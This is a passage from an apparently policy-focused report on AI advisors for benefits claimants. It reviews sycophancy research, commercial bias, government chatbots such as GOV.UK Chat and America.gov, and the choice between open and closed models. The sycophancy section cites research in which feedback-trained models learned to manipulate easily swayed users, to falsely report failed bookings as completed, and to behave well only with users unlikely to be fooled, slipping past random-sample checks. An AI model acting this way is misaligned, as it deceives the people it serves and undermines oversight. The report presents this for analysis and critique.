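The contrary evidence comes from conversations in which nobody had told the model to sell. Tannenbaum (2026), in *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, searched old conversations with OpenAI's models for requests such as "which should I buy". Of 279 first replies, 63 used words of recommendation and 109 used qualifying phrases such as "it depends". None contained any of the listed sales phrases, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". Newer answers from GPT-5.4 also contained no such phrases when people asked for a recommendation, but the phrases appeared for about 10 percent of prompts that explicitly mentioned buying or booking.

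This fits the idea that a general assistant behaves like an advisor unless someone tells it otherwise, but it is weak evidence of loyalty. A reply can steer a buyer towards one brand without using any of the listed phrases, and counting words can't show whether the recommended product was the right one. The older conversations ended in July 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads. Tannenbaum also works for a company that tracks how AI assistants present brands, although a finding that ChatGPT is bad at selling doesn't obviously promote that service.

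In a pilot, he gave a model five invented shopping scenarios, once as a general assistant and once as a sales representative. The model offered a concrete next step in all five cases as a sales representative and in two as an assistant. In each role, it clearly chose the right product in three cases. Five scenarios are too few to support any general claim, but the result is consistent with the larger studies, which found that a model's commercial behaviour depends heavily on its instructions.

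An assistant with no sponsor can still favour some sellers. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked three commercial models to choose among ten skincare products that differed only in name, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. The preference was weak, because they chose an invented brand about half the time once its rating was 0.075 stars higher. When an invented brand's description cited a made-up clinical trial, the models chose it 73 percent of the time, even with the same rating and price as its rival.

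No advertiser had paid for these results. Sellers could get the same ones by publishing web pages that a model will find and treat as reliable. A claims company could publish an official-looking guide saying that new applications succeed more often than appeals, and any advisor that searched the web might repeat it. An advisor that used only statutes, official guidance and vetted charity leaflets would be much less exposed to this. A company or a government could build one, though a government that chose the documents could leave out those that helped claimants most.

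### Flattery without a sponsor

An advisor can also mislead people by telling them what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from a standard training method in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If they prefer answers that agree with the user, the model learns to agree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, and sometimes choose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one.

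The best-known failure happened at OpenAI in April 2025, ten months before ChatGPT had ads. An update made GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Users in its trials had liked the new version. Some of the company's testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

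*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than human advisors did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated these answers as better, trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. The researchers assigned the answers at random, so the flattery caused these differences, at least in the short term and for personal quarrels.

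Models also give way when users disagree with them. *SycEval* (2025), by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, asked three commercial models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputed the answers. In about 15 percent of cases the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. A commercial owner can train against flattery when it wants to. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, soon after being publicly embarrassed over the problem, it reported that flattering replies on a test designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent.

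A low average rate of manipulation can hide serious cases. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Some models learned to manipulate users for better ratings, and a booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with nearly everyone else. An operator that checked a random sample of a few dozen conversations could easily miss this behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the study shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often real products manipulate users.

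A flattering advisor would agree with whatever the man with the bad back already thought. If he were angry, it would tell him his appeal was strong, and if he were tired and wanted to stop, it would tell him he had done enough. An advisor trained on clients' approval would have struggled to learn to recommend guilty pleas the way Philadelphia's public defenders did.

### The value of a returning user

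A company that sells subscriptions or advertising benefits when users return, and flattery brings them back. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI later withdrew had done well in tests partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI disputes that it aims for this, saying in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares more about whether people accomplish what they came for than how long they stay.

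The clearest evidence of chatbots discouraging users from leaving comes from companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about four in ten, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as inducing guilt or hinting at something interesting to come. In their experiments, such tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. One of the six apps never used these tactics, so companies can choose to avoid them.

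Someone with a benefits question, unlike someone seeking companionship, usually wants to finish the conversation. There is much less evidence that general assistants prolong such conversations. The more likely harm is that the chatbot stays agreeable and keeps answering when it should refer the user to a lawyer, who might give unwelcome advice and whose work earns the chatbot's operator nothing.

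### What public funding would change

Public funding could remove sponsors from AI advice. A public body that bans advertising and commissions has no reason to favor an airline or claims company, and it doesn't need users to renew a subscription. An ad-free commercial plan also removes sponsors, so Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus protects people from ads while it lasts. If a contractor ran the public service, it might use the service to promote its own products, so the public body would have to forbid this in the contract and check the answers.

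Models would still obey their operator if the operator were a public agency. In the flight experiments, merely mentioning sponsorship in the instructions made many models recommend a worse option to the user. A benefits agency could add a similar line about the cost of appeals. None of these studies tested that, and models might resist an instruction to discourage a disabled claimant more than one to sell a flight, but their record with payday loans gives little reason to expect this. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving a model several hundred refused claims, with and without a line asking it to keep appeals down, and counting how often it recommended appealing.

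Public funding would not remove models' preference for familiar brands, their susceptibility to fabricated evidence, or their tendency to flatter, because models acquire all three in training. A public body that rents or downloads a commercial model gets whatever flattery the developer did not remove. One that trains its own model on people's ratings, which are cheap to collect and look democratic, could recreate the problem.

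A government also has reasons to want approval, since a well-liked service is easier to defend at budget time. If it judged its advisor by satisfaction surveys and kept whichever version scored best, it would repeat OpenAI's mistake of April 2025 and reward flattery. Flattery would sometimes conflict with the wish to save money, encouraging a hopeless appeal while the need for savings discouraged a good one. But the two pressures would not cancel out, because both would push the advisor to tell a tired claimant inclined to give up that giving up was sensible.

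The public body could instead judge the advisor by what happened to people afterwards. A benefits agency can find this out more easily than a company can, because it holds the records of who appealed and who won. It would need to choose the measure carefully. If it judged the advisor by the share of users' appeals that succeeded, the advisor would score best by recommending only appeals that were certain to succeed, and would advise against doubtful ones that were still worth bringing.

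## Government chatbots in use and what has been measured

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, probably has the most complete published test record of any government chatbot. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, tested it with more than 10,000 people before opening it to the public. GDS scored the answers by how well they matched official guidance. It did not check whether people went on to get the benefit or refund they had asked about, and no other government seems to have checked this for its own chatbot.

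### How GOV.UK Chat writes an answer

Suppose the British government has refused a woman Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and she asks GOV.UK Chat how to challenge the decision. Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the main steps.

1. GDS prepares the documents in advance. It favours authoritative, up-to-date pages, leaves out any that contain personal information, and splits each page into sections that keep their headings.
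2. When her question arrives, a safety filter checks that it is appropriate, and a language model decides what kind of message it is. Greetings, requests for advice and questions that guidance can answer each get a different kind of response. If the question is ambiguous, Chat can ask what she means.
3. Search software turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for sections with similar numbers. It can therefore find a page about disputing a decision even if she wrote that they "turned me down".
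4. The software re-ranks the results by type of document, so that current guidance should come above an old press release.
5. The language model, currently Anthropic's Claude, receives the best sections and writes an answer. Its instructions tell it to use only GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages. If the guidance covers only part of her question, it gives a partial answer.
6. Another safety filter checks the finished answer before she sees it.

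With this design, GDS can change an answer by correcting a page, and the woman can follow a link to check what she has read. A claims company can't distort Chat's answers by publishing an official-looking guide on its own website. But if the search misses the page on appeal deadlines, a better model won't make up for it.

Her wording also affects whether Chat can answer. "How do I challenge this?" can be answered from guidance, but "Is it worth challenging?" is a request for advice. GDS treats such requests as ones Chat can't fulfil, though it tries to give the user another way forward. GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), lists among the safeguards that Chat "does not attempt to provide advice".

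### What 90 percent accuracy means

The UK's Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, one on the web and a smaller one in the GOV.UK app. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the figures.

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |
| Survey responses analysed | 576 | 45 |

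Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent in the latest. GDS credits both its own data scientists and better underlying models. Subject experts and automated tools, some of them language models, scored the answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for content published on GOV.UK. Many of the failed answers addressed only part of the question.

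An incomplete answer can be harmless or seriously harmful. If Chat told the woman how to challenge the decision but left out the deadline, she could lose her case even though everything in the answer was true. A single accuracy score doesn't show how many failures were of this kind.

Chat answered 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy figure covers only those answers, about 79 percent of in-scope questions (0.88 × 0.90) got an accurate answer. That could still be much better than waiting on hold, but GDS did not compare Chat with its telephone staff.

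GDS also reports that 73 percent of app users in a follow-up survey found Chat useful and 64 percent were satisfied. It analysed 45 responses, so these percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people. The margin of error on the 73 percent is about 13 points either way. People who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, but GDS put accuracy first.

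The pilots also included 508 attempts to trick Chat into giving an inappropriate or harmful response, all of which failed. This is good evidence about embarrassing answers but little evidence about answers that are unhelpful in less noticeable ways.

GDS also says Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures. Researchers have built a benchmark, CitizenQuery, that tests models on such questions.

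The larger limitation is that GDS both built the service and ran the evaluation, with help from experts in other departments. Those experts know the rules well, but when a question is about a refused benefit, they may work for the department that refused it. GDS does not mention any claimants' representatives among the assessors. Its six criteria include factual accuracy, completeness and "reputational safety", and it checks facts against GOV.UK. None of the criteria measures whether the answer helped a person get what the law entitles them to.

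### Use since the launch

GDS opened Chat to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicising it, and launched it officially on 14 May. By then more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS reported that Chat performed at the same level as in the recent pilot.

The app had 563,000 registered users that month, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026), so only about 1.4 percent of them had tried Chat. Trendall also reports the government's estimate that some of its call centres take around 100,000 calls a day and that Chat could deal with up to half of the queries. In its first seven weeks, before any publicity, Chat handled about 300 questions a day, so it was still far from replacing the telephone.

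By July the app had passed 600,000 downloads, but GDS's *GOV.UK app* (2026) still put the number of Chat users only in the "thousands". The questions it quotes include whether there is financial help for someone unable to work. When a reader asked in the comments why the app's store ratings were so poor, GDS replied that people wanted more personalisation. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called the tool experimental. New users see three screens that explain what Chat is for, warn that it can make mistakes, and describe how GDS uses their conversations.

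People without a smartphone can't use Chat yet, but GDS planned to start testing ways to put it on the website later in 2026. The government promises in its press release, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026), that helplines will stay open. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. Chat doesn't offer this, but GDS hopes eventually to hand users over to staff within the same conversation.

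### America.gov and the 2020 election

President Trump unveiled America.gov on 29 September 2026, with Google as technology partner. The site draws on more than 29,000 official sources and answers questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). People can use it without an account and can upload letters from agencies, such as refusal letters, but it can't yet file an appeal for them. It runs on two commercial models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. Joe Gebbia, a co-founder of Airbnb, led its development (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*).

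Reporters immediately asked the US government's new chatbot about politics. On the first day it contradicted President Trump by answering that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election. It also contradicted him about the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and confirmed that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The next day it responded to a question about fraud in the 2020 election with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). That day it still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

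The change was uneven. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Lotz got refusals on the second morning while a colleague in Arkansas was told that Biden had won. Lotz was getting answers again by the time the article appeared that afternoon. Legum called the change censorship, and it may have been, but nobody has established the cause. Someone could have edited the instructions, the two models might treat political questions differently, or some users might have received stored answers, which the site can reuse for up to two hours. A model can also respond differently to a borderline question by chance. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information.

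A few reporters asking the same question can't settle this. Suppose a chatbot refuses a borderline question one time in five, at random. Someone who asked it once a day for two days would have a 16 percent chance (0.8 × 0.2) of getting an answer and then a refusal, even if nobody had changed anything. If a hundred people asked each day and none got a stored answer, there would normally be about 12 to 28 refusals a day. A jump to 60 would show that something had changed, but not whether anyone had intended it.

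A refusal to discuss who won an election does little direct harm, because most people don't need a benefits portal for that information. The episode matters because an unexplained change in advice on appeals would look the same from outside, and fewer reporters would be checking. When earlier administrations interfered with lawyers for the poor, they usually had to pass a law or dismiss somebody. The next version of America.gov, due in early 2027, is also planned to let people complete applications and renewals, which would make the site harder to avoid.

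### Health answers from official sources

America.gov is advertised as answering only from official sources, so its accuracy depends on theirs. Its health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long promoted doubts about vaccines. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong (Gounder, 2026, *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Thirty-seven questions chosen by one doctor can't give a reliable error rate, but unlike the government's own testers, Gounder could judge the answers against medical knowledge and not just against the government's pages.

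A chatbot's answer can match its official source and still be wrong. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of Kennedy's agencies, changed its website to say that "vaccines do not cause autism" is not an evidence-based claim, although large studies have repeatedly found no link. A chatbot that repeated the new wording would match its source but mislead parents. Under GDS's criteria, which check facts against government pages, such an answer could count as accurate.

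Kennedy's department had already had trouble with a simpler AI service, the assistant on realfood.gov, a nutrition site it promoted in a Super Bowl advertisement. The site just sent users to Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*. Some users received suggestions about which foods to insert into the rectum. Ynet's *White House embarrassment* reports that the usual filters against dangerous advice appeared to be missing. People often try to provoke a new chatbot, so these answers are weak evidence of what an ordinary user would have seen. But by sending people to a company's general chatbot, the department gave up most of the control that GDS has over documents, instructions and checks.

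### New York City's unlawful advice

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on a public website in the autumn of 2023, a few months after GDS built its first prototype. The city corrected the chatbot after launch, whereas GDS tested Chat for more than two years before opening it to all users of its app.

In 2024, reporters from the non-profit newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY found that New York City's chatbot gave unlawful advice. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that it suggested employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. It also told shopkeepers they could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and got the minimum wage wrong. The reporters chose the questions, so their findings don't give an error rate, but the minimum wage error shows that the chatbot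 failed at its basic task as a business service.

These mistakes did not serve the city, which wants businesses to obey its laws. In several cases, the chatbot told users they could do something profitable at the expense of waiters or tenants. The problem was inaccuracy rather than bias toward the city. A government could fix every mistake of this kind and still have a chatbot that discouraged people from appealing its decisions.

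Kevin Kim, the official in charge of small business services, had understood the risk of wrong answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes him on an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds and led to a lawsuit: "That can't happen to government." After the reports, the city kept the chatbot running, improved some answers and added a warning not to treat its responses as legal advice. It also seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would answer, which can reduce errors but leaves more people without help.

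Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and promised to close it to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had spent $100 million on MyCity, the wider digital project that included the chatbot, and had managed the project poorly.

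The city council had meanwhile passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the city's automated tools and handle complaints about them. New York closed its bad chatbot before this office existed. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget included $1.4 million for six staff, but in July there was still no sign of it, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

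### Singapore, Malaysia and Canada

Singapore was testing a chatbot for official information in August 2026. The agencies behind it said it would not replace helplines or the officers who speak to the public, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026). In 2021, Singapore's health ministry suspended an older chatbot after it gave advice on safe sex in reply to a question about a child with Covid.

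Malaysia has relaunched its MyGOV chatbot with the ability to retrieve a person's own government records. The Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau tried it and found that it still got basic answers wrong (*MyGOV AI chatbot is back but it gets some answers wrong*, 2026). Access to records would help someone who has been refused a benefit, but it also gives users more reason to trust a wrong answer, because answers that draw on their history appear to fit their case.

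Canada provides a rare example of an outside audit. In 2025 its auditor general, who reports to Parliament and not to the revenue agency, asked the agency's chatbot, Charlie, six tax questions. Charlie answered two correctly, and other publicly available AI chatbots did better on the same questions. Six questions are far too few to rank the chatbots, and Charlie was an older system, but the audit did compare a public service with commercial ones.

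### Courts and legal aid

Courts have been cautious about chatbots because a person who acts on a wrong answer can lose a house or an inheritance. Alaska's court system planned to spend about three months building one to help people deal with a dead relative's property, but the work took well over a year, NBC News reported in January 2026. In testing, the chatbot referred people to the alumni network of an Alaska law school that doesn't exist. The team wrote 91 test questions but cut the list to 16 because checking all the answers took too long. Having people check the answers was the expensive part, since running the system cost roughly 11 cents for 20 questions.

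Legal aid bodies and universities have built similar services. Legal Aid of North Carolina has a chatbot that gives legal information on civil matters. In Quebec, researchers at the University of Montreal built JusticeBot, which asks tenants and landlords about their dispute and shows them the relevant rules and similar past cases. Thousands of people have used it, but usage figures don't measure whether anyone got a better result. Most of these disputes are with a landlord or a neighbour, so the state has little to lose from good advice.

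Citizens Advice, a British charity, helps people challenge the government over benefits. Its advisers have tried an assistant called Caddy, which the government's AI team helped to build. An adviser types a client's question, Caddy drafts an answer from trusted sources, and a supervisor checks it before the adviser uses it. The government reported that in a trial in six local offices, supervisors found about 80 percent of the drafts ready to use, and advisers got answers in about half the time.

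Caddy's 80 percent can't be compared with GOV.UK Chat's 90 percent because the questions and standards differed. Supervisors also caught the other 20 percent of Caddy's answers before they reached a client. The charity can't serve millions of people this way, since a supervisor has to check every answer. But this means that the person who decides what the client is told works for an organization that doesn't benefit from fewer appeals.

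### Stating guidance and giving advice

Nearly all of these services state official guidance. Few give people advice that goes against the interest of the government that runs them, and GOV.UK Chat avoids giving advice as a matter of policy.

Guidance can still help people challenge the state. Governments publish how to appeal their decisions, so a chatbot that found the right page could tell the man with the bad back that he has 60 days to appeal. If he would otherwise miss the deadline only because he didn't know about it, that fact could help him more than anything else an advisor might say.

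But to decide whether to appeal, he also needs some idea of his chances. Most people in his position lose the first stage of an appeal, in which another official reviews the file. About half of those who go on to a hearing before a judge then win. A good advisor would tell him to expect a refusal at the first stage and to carry on. A chatbot that only explained the procedure could list both stages correctly without giving him any reason to persist.

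| What he might ask | What a good answer adds | Would official guidance be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| How do I appeal? | The 60 days, the form and where to send it | Usually |
| Should I appeal or apply again? | That a new application could lose him months of back payments | Partly, if he can apply the rule to his own case |
| What was wrong with my application? | Which doctor's letter is missing from the file | No, someone has to read the file |
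| Do people like me win? | Success rates at each stage, and how his case differs | Rarely; the figures are usually published separately |
| Is the rule they used lawful? | Any court challenge to the rule, and where to find a lawyer | No, the agency writes the guidance |

A public chatbot that only states guidance leaves advice to commercial companies, because people will still ask for it and can turn to ChatGPT. There are still reasonable grounds for stopping at guidance. A chatbot that declines to advise people on claims against the government avoids giving them slanted advice. GDS can also check guidance against a published page, which it can't do for advice on whether a particular appeal is worth bringing.

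### A test with refused claims

Researchers could test how a government chatbot handles questions about contesting a decision, such as a refused disability claim, without access to the chatbot's instructions. They could write 200 realistic questions of this kind and 200 neutral ones about the same benefits, such as how to report a change of address, and put all 400 to the government chatbot and a commercial assistant. Specialists in benefits law would then check the answers for serious mistakes, including omissions, without knowing which system wrote each one.

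The government chatbot might do worse on the contested questions only because they are harder. Comparing it with the commercial assistant helps account for this. Let C be the share of contested questions answered with a serious mistake, and N the same share for neutral questions.

lean = (C − N) for the government chatbot − (C − N) for the commercial assistant

Suppose the government chatbot makes serious mistakes on 10 percent of neutral questions and 25 percent of contested ones, and the commercial assistant on 15 and 18 percent. The error rate rises by 15 percentage points for the government chatbot and 3 for the commercial assistant, so the lean is 12 points. With 200 questions of each type, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a lean of 12 would be just large enough to take seriously. Grading the test's 800 answers at ten minutes each would take one specialist about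 133 hours, or less than a month.

A lean of 12 points would not prove that anyone had meant to discourage claimants. Official guidance might cover appeals less fully than applications, and a chatbot limited to that guidance would have the same gaps. In that case claimants would lose the same money, but the agency would need to improve its guidance rather than the chatbot's instructions.

The graders should also record whether each mistake makes a person more or less likely to appeal in time. Telling the man he had 90 days to appeal could make him miss the deadline, while telling him he had 30 would probably just make him hurry. Mistakes caused by a lack of information should include both kinds, so a chatbot whose mistakes nearly all discouraged appeals would deserve suspicion even if it made few of them.

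Some of the questions should come from people close to giving up. The researchers could describe the same refused claim twice, once with "How do I appeal?" and once with "I'm exhausted. Is there any point in going on?" Both answers should mention the deadline and the back payments, since these are the same in both cases. The researchers should repeat the whole test several times a year, including after any budget that promises savings on benefits.

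## Tests of the models a public body could use

A public body could rent a commercial model, run an open-weight one, or train its own. Before choosing, it could ask several models the same 400 questions about benefits. Open-weight models now do well enough in published tests to be realistic options for this work, though none of those tests covers contested claims.

| Foundation | Who can change its behaviour | If the supplier withdraws |
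|---|---|---|
| Rented commercial model | The company, by retraining or replacing it; the public body, through instructions, documents and filters | The public body has to move to another model and test the service again |
| Open-weight model | The public body, which can also train it further | The public body's copy keeps working but stops improving |
| State-trained model | The public developer, from the choice of training data onwards | The state is the supplier, so the model goes out of date if the funding stops |

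### Why GOV.UK Chat rents its model

*GOV.UK Chat*, a record that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, describes this division of control. The Government Digital Service (GDS) does not train Claude, the Anthropic model it uses, but monitors it for changes that might affect the service. The model runs inside GDS's own account on Amazon's cloud, which limits who can see people's questions. GDS also tells the model to ignore what it learned in training, though a model can't reliably do that.

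The filter that checks each finished answer is a language model. It also removes anything that amounts to advice, a restriction chosen by GDS, not Anthropic. Claude is the only text-generating model in the record, so the filter probably misses some of the errors made by the model that writes the answers.

A reader of GDS's blog asked why GDS had not hosted an open-weight model itself. The lead product manager replied that the team had also tested open models, and had chosen the model that gave the most accurate answers without taking too long (GDS). GDS has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell how close the open models came or whether newer ones would do better than the chosen model.

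GDS has already changed supplier once. A minister told the House of Lords that earlier versions of Chat had used OpenAI's models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). The switch was probably easier because GDS keeps its own search index and test questions with ideal answers, so it can try a new model on the same material. GDS also switched before the public launch, and replacing a model at short notice in a busy service would be harder. The minister also said that civil servants had developed Chat entirely within GDS, but DSIT lists engineering support from Anthropic, which GDS would lose if it stopped using Anthropic's models.

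A supplier can also unintentionally fail its customers. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its Kimi K3 model, because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights within days, and once it did, anyone with enough machines could run K3 without a subscription.

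The public body must then find those machines itself. Britain's Department for Business and Trade hosts some language models itself and has tried running larger models on smaller machines to save money, which may reduce performance (DBT's *Using self-hosted large language models (LLMs) securely in government* (2025)).

### How CitizenQuery scores an answer

Outside tests are more valuable because GDS has not published its comparison. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on questions about British government services. The researchers, mostly from the Open Data Institute (a British non-profit) and NASA, collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK. They had a language model write questions that each page could answer, worded like real posts on Reddit and similar forums. This produced 22,066 questions, each with a reference answer taken from the page. Seven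 of the models answered 7,355 of the questions, and the other four, all ChatGPT models, answered a sample of 500.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. If the reference has K facts, and the answer makes M claims of which S are supported, then

precision = S / M, recall = S / K (at most 1), score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

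Suppose the reference answer for the woman who was refused a disability benefit contains four facts: that she can ask the department to look again, how to ask, that she has a month to do so, and that she can go to a tribunal afterwards. If a model makes six claims and three of them each match a different one of these facts, its precision is 0.5 (three of six claims), its recall is 0.75 (three of four facts) and its score is 0.6.

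The formula counts supported claims rather than distinct facts, which is a weakness when it is used to assess advice. A model could leave out the one-month deadline, state one of the other facts twice in different words, and score a perfect 1. The researchers found that repeated claims were rare in the answers they checked by hand, but a high score still doesn't guarantee that an answer includes the deadline.

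### Small and open models did well

The table gives the results for models that saw no sample answers first. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond the number of facts in the reference.

| Model | Weights | Mean score | Median score | Declined to answer | Extra claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Closed | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
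| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | Open | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Closed | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | Closed | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | Closed | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Open | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | Closed | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | Closed | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
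| Kimi K2 | Open | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

Three open-weight models came just behind Claude Haiku on the mean score. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, also marked the answers and may have favoured its own style. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash were their companies' smaller, cheaper models, and every company in the table has since released better ones. The results therefore show that a public body could answer routine questions about as well with a model it runs itself as with the closed models tested, but not that open models match the best closed ones.

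The ChatGPT models had the highest medians but middling means, so their typical answers were excellent but some were very bad. A model that scored 0.95 on 85 percent of questions and zero on the rest would have nearly the same mean and spread as ChatGPT 5.2. All four ChatGPT models show this pattern, so the separate sample or the way the researchers ran the models could partly explain it. If the pattern is real, about one answer in seven could be nearly useless, and a claimant would have no way to tell which ones.

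The Open Data Institute gives examples of serious mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate required a court order. GPT-OSS told someone caring for an orphan that they could get Guardian's Allowance only if they were the guardian of a child who had died. Someone who believed that answer would probably not apply.

GOV.UK answers every question in the test, so an ideal model would never have declined to answer. Majithia and colleagues are concerned that the models hardly ever declined, but the real problem is that they answered confidently when they were wrong. To test whether a model declines when it should, researchers would need to add questions that the guidance can't answer, such as whether a particular appeal would succeed.

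The models also wrote too much. After seeing three sample answers, six of them made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower, though mostly by small amounts. An operator that shortens answers for tired or anxious claimants should check what the model leaves out.

The models answered from memory, whereas a service like GOV.UK Chat gives its model the relevant pages. Letting the models search would probably raise all the scores and could change how the models rank, because finding a rule in a document is a different skill from remembering it. Majithia and colleagues leave testing with search for later work.

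They also warn that committing to one model for a long time could be "extremely detrimental" when others keep improving. The Open Data Institute says governments should avoid lock-in "at all costs". That goes too far, since every switch means more testing. But the close scores suggest that a public body could keep a second model ready without losing much accuracy.

### Three months behind, or six

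Newer models differ more. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares them on an index that combines many benchmarks, and counts how many days earlier a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

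The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights in November. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't have trained on. Raschka's figures may therefore make open models look slightly better than they are. They also leave out anything the companies have not released.

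A gap of three months seems too small to decide whether a public advisor should use an open model. Anyone who would have trusted the best publicly available model with a benefits question in early September has little reason to reject an equally capable open one in December. Public bodies also take time to adopt new models. In October 2025 DSIT listed a version of Claude dated May 2025 for GOV.UK Chat, so the service was using a model nearly five months old even though it rented from a leading company.

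Most people who can't pay don't use the best commercial model anyway. The man with the bad back would compare the public advisor with a free chatbot, which may switch him to a smaller model after a few messages. A public body running Kimi could offer him something better.

The gap could matter more for a long medical file, where a weaker model might miss the one letter that contradicts the refusal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks under eight hours. But Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and its claim draws on a measure of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, a success rate too low for an appeal. Mozilla also put the best open model's price in September at 60 percent of the leading closed model's, but an advice service would spend far more on referrals to staff than on the model.

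### Apertus, a model trained in public

Switzerland's Apertus is the best-documented attempt by public institutions to train a general model from scratch. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The developers trained the model on 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 chips at once, and left out websites whose owners had opted out. Unlike most developers of open-weight models, they published the training data and code as well as the weights.

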